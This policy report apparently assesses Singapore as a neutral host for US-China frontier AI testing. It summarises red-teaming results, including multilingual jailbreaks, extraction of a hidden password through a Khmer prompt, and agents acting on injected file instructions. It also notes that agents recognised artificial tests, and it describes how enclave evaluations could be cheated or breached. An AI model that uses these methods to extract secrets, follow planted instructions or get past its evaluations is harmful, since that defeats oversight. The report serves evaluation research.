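| Large American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
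| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| American public bodies | New York City's technology office | None |
| Chinese state-backed research bodies | Include Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Include Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT |
| Other official AI safety bodies | Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, EU | Britain, Japan, South Korea, EU |

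The biggest change is that Chinese companies joined. In 2025 the American laboratories discussed research priorities mostly with Chinese academics. A year later, the list included staff from four large Chinese companies and two people from CAICT.

The 2026 list of contributors names no US government body. The companion report cites CAISI's work, but no CAISI staff are listed as contributors. The closest link is probably Elham Tabassi, a former NIST official who contributed from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The list doesn't show whether CAISI declined, was busy or was never invited. Still, nothing in the Consensus indicates that CAISI, the likely American partner for a host country, supports the section on secure evaluation.

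Important Chinese organizations are missing from the list too. They are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which built the Chinese models that CAISI has examined most closely. Alibaba is on the list, which partly makes up for these absences because it also develops advanced open-weight models.

The 2025 report states that contributors gave their views as individuals, and that those views don't necessarily reflect their organisations' positions. An OpenAI researcher, for example, could agree that secure third-party testing is valuable without having the authority to send a model to Singapore.

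### What the agreement is worth

The Singapore Consensus shows that American and Chinese scientists can work through a long technical document together and agree on which problems deserve research. It is not binding, and it contains no promise by any company or government to submit a model for testing.

The agreement on research is looser than the title suggests. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but say that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research goals. A long list can include everyone's concerns because nobody has to give up one item to get another. Testing an unreleased model would force harder choices, since the developer would risk its secrets and perhaps its launch date. The contributors had also chosen to attend a conference on AI safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what security officials in Washington or Beijing would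 accept.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's representatives argue that the document is still useful because it gives governments and developers a shared research roadmap and a common language for working together, and encourages universities to take up safety research. They describe it as a living document and the start of a wider discussion, so in their view it doesn't have to settle everything at once. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a member of both committees, told Euronews (2025) that the report was a promising sign in an "era of geopolitical fragmentation". Max Tegmark of MIT, also a member of both, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns.

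The argument about common language is the most persuasive of these. The Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A report from the Center for a New American Security gave the same range for China's lag and met with suspicion in China. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so the two estimates describe much the same gap. But the Consensus compares open models with closed ones rather than China with America, and staff from Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. A host country could present its own test results in the same way.

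But a common language doesn't give anyone a reason to act, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They doubt that a lack of science is the main obstacle to managing AI risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies do it. Bengio and colleagues call for stronger policies and for rules that would make developers report more of what they know. They also argue that treating AI as a race between great powers isn't in any country's interest.

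Singapore's ministers have since taken up some of the policy questions that the scientists left out. At a forum on China in September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, named safeguards, evaluation and incident reporting as areas where countries could find common ground (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). The same month, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). On October 28, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The pilot would act on one of the clearest areas of mutual interest in the Consensus, and it wouldn't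 require any developer to hand over a model.

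## What can Singapore's testing bodies do today?

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verify Foundation lead Singapore's work on testing AI. Since late 2024, the institute and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) have run or led several international exercises, mostly on how models behave in different languages and how AI agents handle private data. There is no public record of them testing an unreleased frontier model, or leading a test of whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. The American and Chinese governments would have the most reason to want a host to run those tests.

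### The institute and the foundation

Singapore gave the title of AI Safety Institute to an existing national research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, instead of creating a new agency to test AI, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. The centre leads the technical work, while IMDA sets baseline policy and deals with foreign governments, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. IMDA is a statutory board, a type of government agency, so the institute is in effect a state body whose technical work is led from a university. Its listed work is testing, research on AI's effects on society, and international partnerships. The list includes no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

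The centre's main published funding is a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which started in October 2022, before the centre became a safety institute. The grant pays for much more than model testing. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists helping industry to digitalise as one of the centre's jobs, and Singapore AISI mentions a plan to train 100 researchers. The institute's public profile gives no headcount, testing budget or computing capacity. The report on its 2026 test with South Korea lists four of its staff as authors, so the team has at least four people.

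IMDA also has commercial interests to balance. Its *Challenge Report* (2026) describes the agency as an economic developer, a regulator and a promoter of digital inclusion. An AI company might suspect IMDA of going easy on a rival whose investment Singapore wanted, even if it could hardly accuse the agency of favouring America or China.

The AI Verify Foundation is state-owned, although it looks like an industry body. It is a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, and its stated aims include a "neutral platform" for work on testing (AI Verify Foundation, *About the Foundation*). When it started in June 2023, seven premier members were to guide its direction: IMDA, five American companies and Aicadium, an AI company belonging to the Singapore state investor Temasek (Microsoft, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, 2023). There are now nine: IMDA, the AI testing company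 Resaro and seven American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (AI Verify Foundation, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

Chinese companies have had a smaller role. The Edge Singapore named Huawei and SenseTime, along with Meta, among more than 60 general members at the launch. Beijing would have good reason to object if a body that Google and Microsoft help steer graded Chinese models against Google's. If Singapore offered to act as an independent tester, the institute would be easier to defend than that body.

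American and Chinese involvement is more balanced in the foundation's software than in its leadership. Its first toolkit, AI Verify, dates from 2022 and checks older kinds of AI system for fairness, robustness and whether people can explain the systems' decisions. Project Moonshot followed in May 2024 for applications built on language models. It runs benchmarks and supports red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Moonshot's design partners included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Damo Academy, Alibaba's research arm. The institute later used Moonshot in two international exercises.

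Moonshot's core benchmarks cover false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to hostile prompts. AI Verify Foundation gives a sample question about whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish. A company launching a chatbot in Singapore needs these results, but they have little to do with the dangers that might lead the United States and China to take part in a shared test.

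### Checking finished applications

Much of the foundation's work concerns products rather than the models underneath them. In February 2025 it and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. The pairs tested applications in March and April, and GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025) describes a testing guide that draws on the lessons. According to TechNode Global, a main finding was that risks often depend on the industry, language and use, so testers need to involve people who know the subject.

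The pilot's testers sometimes had existing ties to the organisations they tested. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) covers a document assistant at HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police and other home security services. Knovel Engineering, which tested it, was already an HTX industry partner. Using an existing partner may be a sensible way to improve a product, but it would not satisfy a foreign rival.

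In July 2025 the foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, entered a chatbot meant to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mix of Thai and English. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that when testers asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named particular shares in a way users could have taken as investment advice.

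The foundation also accredits private testing firms for 12 months at a time, after checking their technical skill, finances and readiness. A host could use a similar scheme to find outside help quickly. At present, though, accreditation shows that a firm can test commercial AI systems. A firm that can make a bank's chatbot misbehave may not know how to test whether a model can hack into a power company.

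### Five exercises and the models they used

Singapore's experience of international testing comes mainly from these five exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Access | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming challenge, late 2024 | Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23, SEA-LION | Chat through a testing platform | 54 experts in person, 308 people online |
| Multilingual test, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Open weights | 10 languages, about 700 prompts in each |
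| Agent test, 2025 | Four main models, unnamed | No special access reported | 156 leakage and fraud tasks in each of 9 languages, plus 119 cyber tasks |
| Red-teaming challenge, January 2026 | Gemma 3 and a SEA-LION model based on it | Seven simulated applications | More than 80 testers from 14 countries |
| Test with South Korea, 2026 | Three, unnamed | Programming interface | 12 tasks, 720 runs |

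None of the named models is Chinese, though the unnamed ones could include a Chinese model. Claude, Llama and Gemma are American, Mistral is French, and Aya comes from the Canadian company Cohere. SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, comes from AI Singapore, the national AI programme, but the versions in both challenges were built on Google's Gemma.

However, Singapore's engineers have worked with Chinese models. AI Singapore based a later version of SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen (Yicai Global, 2025). Singapore also publishes some test results by developer. GovTech, the government's technology agency, runs the *Responsible AI Bench*, which tests each model on 50 hostile prompts, drawn partly from web forums in Singapore's local English, and plots the scores by developer. But the prompts cover topics such as hate speech and self-harm, so a poor score would embarrass a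 company but not alarm a government.

### Testing in many languages

Two of the exercises belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies. UK AISI lists ten members, including Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union, but not China. In November 2024, Singapore, Britain and the United States led the network's pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1.

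Singapore then led the network's second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes started with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. They translated these into nine other languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese and Malay, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran every test. A separate model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language then reviewed its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

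Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though the results for every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Mandarin, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which an automatic check for refusals could easily miss.

Vij and colleagues stress that these results are only indicative. The main figures come from one run per language, and most languages had few human reviewers. The published account also gives the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters (learned numbers), but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion. This error hardly matters in an exercise about method, but a developer contesting a bad score would cite it.

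The red-teaming challenges relied on people instead of fixed prompts. IMDA ran the first with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, and describes it in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In November 2024, 54 experts from nine countries came to Singapore to look for cultural stereotypes in four models' answers. Another 308 people took part online in December, which is why Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the total as "over 350 participants".

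The experts wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. They submitted 2,209 responses, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them as biased. In 86% of the accepted cases, a single prompt produced the bias. Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the accepted cases, but that isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how many prompts the experts tried in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that the experts' language skills affected this share.

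The challenge set a small precedent, since Chinese experts came to Singapore and looked for faults in an American model with the agreement of the companies involved. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese partner. Each country's team received three of the four models, two of which were American, so the Chinese team must have tested at least one American model. Nobody had to reveal anything secret, because the subject was stereotypes and the testers only chatted with the models.

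In January 2026, more than 80 people tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, including a vending machine and a coding assistant. Concordia AI was the Chinese partner this time. According to IMDA, attacks that exploited the way a model splits text into tokens worked 22% of the time in English and 53% in regional languages, while appeals to politeness, authority or local custom worked 38% of the time in English and 26% in regional languages. Whether models were less secure in English or in regional languages therefore depended on the type of attack.

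In a widely reported example from the challenge, an application with the password SUNFLOWER refused an English request for hints about its "beloved expression", but revealed the word when someone wrote in Khmer that they were learning the language. The two prompts also used different stories, so language alone may not explain the different results. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes another comparison with the same weakness, in which a participant needed 58 techniques and over an hour to get the secret in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. A US-China test would need to use the same request in both languages and repeat it many times.

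Even so, Singapore's language work would be useful to a host. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking showed that a tester who works only in English can miss much of what a model does in Chinese. Singapore has organised tests in both languages and knows how translation and automatic scoring can distort the results.

### Testing agents

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was about agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks. The United States did not take part.

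In Singapore's strand, an agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's data or money elsewhere. Others left an important detail unclear, such as which of two people with the same name should receive an email. The larger model handled about 46% of tasks acceptably on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%.

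Those figures combine safety and competence in a single score, so the agents did not necessarily do harm in the remaining cases. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Automatic judging was also less reliable than it had been for chat. Human reviewers disagreed with one judge model on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. If a host tested an American model in English and a Chinese one in Mandarin, and used a judge model to score them, the Chinese developer could complain with some justification. Testing both models in both languages would help, as would having people check the scores.

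Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One agreed to invent a false identity for a government application, and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to unrealistic tools, such as a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub that didn't accept the search terms the real site accepts.

Singapore and South Korea tried to fix several of these problems in their own test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing a public help page. The files contained passwords, health details or internal notes that a careful worker would leave out, but nobody attacked the agents. Each job had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, with separate scores for correctness and safety. If an agent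 never sent the email that might have leaked a secret, the testers marked the safety question as not applicable, so the agent earned no credit for failing early.

No model did every task both correctly and safely. In Singapore's runs of a South Korean scenario about security reports, the models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of the runs were fully safe. The models exposed information while doing what the user asked.

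The two institutes also built their test systems separately, to see whether they would get the same answers. They used the same tasks, the same judge and the same three models, and ran each task ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs that were fully correct on the six tasks Singapore designed.

| Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 38% | 42% |
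| B (closed) | 58% | 35% |
| C (open-weight) | 50% | 43% |

Model B ranked first in Singapore and last in South Korea. Its safety results barely changed, with every run fully safe in one system and all but one in the other, but its scores for how well it did the work differed. The systems also differed in several details, including the tools, the limits on each run and how the agent could question a simulated user. Baek and colleagues did not isolate which of these mattered.

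This is probably Singapore's most useful result for a US-China test. The two institutes were on good terms, had agreed the tasks in advance and had no national champion to protect, yet their systems ranked the models differently. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory ran the same tasks separately, they should expect differences at least as large, even if neither side cheated. A host could reduce these differences by running one system for both sides, though the two governments would first have to agree on it.

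### What a US-China test would require

Britain's strand of the agent exercise was closer to what a US-China test would need. The testers used 40 difficult hacking problems from Cybench and 79 from another benchmark, Intercode. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also puts the number of members in that role at three. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. Singapore, which was leading the other strand, is not listed in either group.

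In the cyber strand, an unnamed model used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet it solved hardly any more problems when the testers doubled the limit. This result is relevant to the dispute over Kimi K3's token limit. A developer who complains that a limit is too low may still be right, especially about a newer model that uses extra tokens well, but testers have to raise the limit to find out.

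Singapore may have relevant skills that it doesn't advertise, because security agencies rarely publish tests of this kind. Its Cyber Security Agency has run a competition on making language models secure, and set up an office in 2023 with $62 million to turn security research into products, according to the agency's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1*. But defending a model against jailbreaks is different work from measuring whether it can attack a company's network. Biological testing would also need secure ways to handle the questions, and specialists who can tell a workable laboratory procedure from one that is plausible but wrong. Singapore AISI lists multilingual tests and agent tests as its two areas of focus, and doesn't mention biology.

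The published agent tests are also short by frontier standards. Singapore capped each run in its test with South Korea at 60 steps, which was enough for office tasks. Britain and the United States allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt in their cyber tests. An agent working for that long can fill its memory, crash its tools or try to escape the test environment, so testers need more computing power, stronger isolation and people who can read very long records.

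The other large gap is access. The five exercises used published weights, ordinary interfaces or simulated applications, and none reported testing a closed model with its safeguards removed. Singapore would depend on the developers for that kind of access, or for access to any unreleased model.

### How Singapore compares with Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger. By its own figures from 2025, it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. One year of that budget is more than twice Singapore's entire S$50 million grant. Singapore publishes no comparable figures for staff or computing power, so the gap in testing capacity could be larger or smaller than the gap in funding.

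Britain's experience with unreleased models matters at least as much as funding. A team with early access learns how a developer's systems work, can ask its engineers about odd results, and gets practice at finishing tests before a launch. Developers also learn whether the team keeps secrets. Singapore would have to build that track record with American and Chinese companies at the same time.

The difference also shows in red teaming. In spring 2025 the British institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). Singapore's first challenge collected about 5,300 submissions over two rounds, and reviewers accepted 3,222. The British competition was open to a large online crowd, while Singapore brought in linguists and sociologists to find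 problems that hackers might not recognise. But more attempts give a much better chance of finding a rare and dangerous failure.

Singapore is stronger at organising. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each institute's role in the network's three joint exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore helped to lead all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya contributed translations and analysis but had no documented role in running a model. Singapore has therefore already persuaded other governments to work with its tools, though all of them belonged to a network that did not include China.

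### What Singapore could borrow

Money is probably the easiest shortage to fix. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) describes a government plan to spend over S$1 billion by 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities. A modest share would pay for a serious testing team, but Singapore might struggle to recruit one because experienced testers are scarce and many work for the developers or for the British and American governments.

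Borrowing help would affect Singapore's neutrality, but how much depends on what it borrows. Open-source software does little harm, because both sides can read the code. Britain's Inspect is already widely used, and South Korea built its half of the data-leakage test on it. CAISI has published its version of Cybench, which the network used in its cyber strand. For general procedure, Singapore could also follow NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guide to best practice, though China was not a member of the network.

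Secret test questions are harder to borrow. If CAISI lent Singapore an unpublished benchmark such as PortBench, Singapore could run it competently, but Beijing would still see it as an American test. Adan and colleagues call this "execution without design". If Singapore instead wrote the questions and Britain ran them, Singapore could not repeat or extend a test without British help. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator independent only if it controls its methods and conclusions, can carry out and repeat its tests, and has the means to continue over time.

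Staff on loan would bring the skills that Singapore most needs, but also their employers' interests. Chinese officials would see a team of British and American secondees as an extension of CAISI. Singapore could also invite people from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab. That would make the team more balanced, but American and Chinese testers would then be working together, with all the risks of a joint test. Singapore might do better to hire specialists directly and make them answerable only to the institute. That would take longer, and some American and Chinese officials would still look first at the specialists' nationalities.

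Singapore could rent computing power from the large American cloud companies, several of which help steer the AI Verify Foundation. But a Chinese developer would be reluctant to put unreleased weights on those companies' machines, as an American developer would be to put them on Alibaba's. Publicly owned machines in Singapore would cost more but avoid that objection.

The network can provide methods and contacts, but it can't serve as a neutral sponsor. Britain coordinates it, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* notes, and NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". Singapore could remain a member and still run a separate US-China test, as long as Singapore, rather than the network, chose the tests and published the findings.

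Singapore can't use Britain's access to unreleased models. It would have to persuade American and Chinese companies, one at a time, to give it access too.

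## How could a host test a model without exposing either side's secrets?

An outside test risks exposing the developer's weights and the tester's questions. If the developer learns the questions, it may train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then poor evidence of ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it covered.

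Governments also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a good question about a pathogen or a power grid can reveal what a state knows and fears. Yet many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a system that lets auditors examine a private model in many ways, but requires the model's owner to read and approve all of their code. That could be acceptable in a test for biased answers, but in a test of weapons knowledge it would reveal to the developer much of what the tester wanted to hide.

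If a model's weights are published, a host can test it privately on its own computers. The arrangements below therefore matter mainly for closed American models and for unreleased models from either country.

### Three places to run the test

In the simplest arrangement, testers in Singapore would send questions to the developer's servers in California or Hangzhou and score the answers. The weights would never move, so nobody would need legal permission to send them abroad. But the developer's servers would receive the questions as plain text. Developers can promise not to record them, and Trask and colleagues say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. A promise may be enough between Google and a friendly institute, but it is much less reassuring if the tester thinks a government could order the company to break it.

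A sealed machine in the host country would hold both the model's weights and the tests. The host would probably want to seal it with both an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, and hardware encryption, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading its memory. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* describes a commercial precedent for the air gap, the government's use of Google's air-gapped cloud. But Google wants to sell that product, and it would need more persuading to place an unreleased model in Singapore so that China could learn how dangerous it was.

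Third, the testers could go to the developer, work on its computers and take away only their findings. This can give them very deep access. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators who obtain copies of frontier weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, for instance as its employees. Britain's institute has partly adopted this approach. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's staff working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards.

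A host's testers would have to win that kind of trust in both countries. American officials might worry about a Singaporean who had spent a month inside OpenAI and was about to fly to Hangzhou, and Chinese officials would worry about testers going from Chinese developers to American ones. The developer would also control the computers, so it could record the tests.

Hardware encryption can improve any of the three, because the protected machine can be anywhere. In the most advanced trial so far, it ran in the developer's own cloud.

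### A double-blind session, step by step

The method depends on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, even while a program is using it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for its processors, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine one.

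Chip makers developed enclaves to protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer. Trask and colleagues extend the idea to two parties who want to hide things from each other. The session below follows their procedure, which fingerprints the software. It also fingerprints the weights and the questions, as a test between rivals should.

1. **Rehearse.** The two sides agree on what the test will do and who will receive the results. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the tests, which have the right format but contain no secrets. Each can then get its code working without seeing the other's real files.

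2. **Take fingerprints.** Each side runs its files through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and finding two files with the same one would take around 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The sides exchange strings before the session, so the developer can't swap the model afterwards and the tester can't claim to have asked different questions. The tester should first add a long random number to its file. Otherwise the developer could guess at the questions, hash each guess and look for a match.

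3. **Check the machine.** One party starts the enclave, which gives it the power to turn the enclave off but no other privilege. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before passing control to it, and the chip signs the results. This is remote attestation: evidence, which someone in another country can check, of what software a machine is running. Each side compares the hashes with those it gets by building the same software from public source code. It also sends a fresh random number that the signed reply must include, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The check protects both sides from a machine set up to copy their files.

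4. **Load the files.** Each side sends its files over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave it has just checked. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

5. **Approve the code.** Both sides also bring programs, parts of which may be trade secrets. A side can black out those parts, and the software then checks that they use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve. This is meant to stop either side from smuggling in a program that steals the other's files.

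6. **Run the tests and release the results.** The enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the agreed outputs to the agreed recipients. These might be full answers for the tester, or only scores for everyone.

7. **Erase.** When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory. The keys to anything saved on disk existed only in that memory, so they disappear as well. The host keeps the fingerprints, the signed attestation and the results as a record.

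### What the pilots have shown

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software called PySyft, ran the first trial across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the deliberately tiny test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's data. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which moving the files and computing the results took only 71 seconds.

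*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset, and the testers could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

The second trial used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27, 2026 that outside testers had examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers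 couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

Singapore's institute now has some experience that is directly relevant to hosting, but the trial was modest in scale. The model was already on sale, and it was a small member of its family, able to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues give the slowdown as under 5%, but they took that figure from an Nvidia article rather than measuring it during the session. They report no test scores because their aim was to show that the procedure worked. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined.

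The trial left some gaps. Google's code for running the model relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting everything. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint, because the build process requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

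Google was therefore the developer under test, the owner of the cloud and part of the checking process. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but in this trial the cloud company also had the most to gain from seeing the questions. There is no sign that Google cheated, and AVERI accepted the terms knowingly, but a Chinese tester examining an American model would probably refuse the same terms. A host could reduce this conflict of interest by owning the machine and having each side verify the attestation for itself.

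The American government is exploring the same tools. NIST has a research agreement with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, and CAISI is the part of NIST involved, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. CAISI's experience could make American officials more willing to accept a PySyft session in Singapore. Chinese officials might like the software less because CAISI has used it, although their engineers could read the public code.

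Open Philanthropy, an American funder, granted $10,943,400 over two years for work on using enclaves to evaluate frontier models, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. That gives a rough idea of what such a system costs to develop, but not what one session costs. The larger burden for a host may be people's time. Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. Their partners were on good terms, whereas security agencies in Washington and Beijing would read the code far more suspiciously.

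### Would it work for the largest models?

Encryption slows a model down only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low numbers, but they publish the bad results too:

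| Job on Nvidia B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a model on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one chip, with standard software settings | About 35–39% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

The slowdown comes from communication. With protection on, each instruction from the main processor to the AI chip passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions, protection made the step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into a single package, protection made the step only 4% longer.

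Testers sometimes retrain a model to remove its refusals, and a training slowdown of 10–13% would be tolerable for that. A 35% slowdown in a cyber test could be more serious. If the test had a time limit, a developer could argue that the host's settings had lowered its model's score. Limiting tokens instead of time would avoid that dispute.

Model size is the harder problem. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight of them has about 1,460. That is enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A model with two trillion would fit only if the developer compressed it, which might change its behaviour. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of protected machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing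 of this traffic could leak information about the model. For now, a host could promise a double-blind test of a mid-sized model with much more confidence than a test of one of the largest models.

Testing AI agents takes more work. Both pilots fed prompts to a model and collected the answers. In a hacking test, the model also needs tools and simulated computers to attack. These would all have to be inside the protected environment, and both sides would have to approve the code.

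### How a session could still go wrong

The developer might submit one model and deploy another. Fingerprints prove that the file in the enclave is the one the developer registered, but not that customers use the same one. With an open-weight model, anyone can hash the published weights and compare. With a closed model, the developer would have to let outsiders check the attestation of the machines that serve its customers, and again after every update. The host could also ask the public service some harmless questions and compare the answers with those from the enclave. That might expose a crude substitution, though not a model that differed only in rare situations.

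Even an honest developer will change its model after the test. A small correction produces a new fingerprint, so strictly speaking the test result no longer applies, even if the model behaves as before. Besides the weights, the product customers use includes hidden instructions, filters and tools that affect what the model does. A host would need to record these too, and agree beforehand which changes require a new test.

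Outputs can also leak either side's secrets from the enclave. If the developer sees the answers, it can often work out the questions. In the AVERI trial, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which protected its prompts but meant Google could not check the scoring.

A dishonest tester could also try to steal the model by writing a scoring program that hides pieces of the weights in its results. The agreed list of operations wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the tester is supposed to receive the results. The best defence is to keep the results small. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry fewer than 7 bits of information. A trillion one-byte weights amount to 8 trillion bits, far more than any plausible number of scores could carry. But a tester who took home a gigabyte of transcripts from each session could in theory extract the whole model in a thousand sessions.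 Transcripts are useful because they show why a model failed, so a host could let testers read them in a guarded room and take away only scores and short notes.

Physical access to the machine is another risk. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech defeated the protection in Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory, SecurityWeek reports. Their attack, TEE.fail, can recover the keys that a machine uses to prove it is genuine. Someone with those keys can also get around Nvidia's protection and run AI software unprotected. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to CyberInsider.

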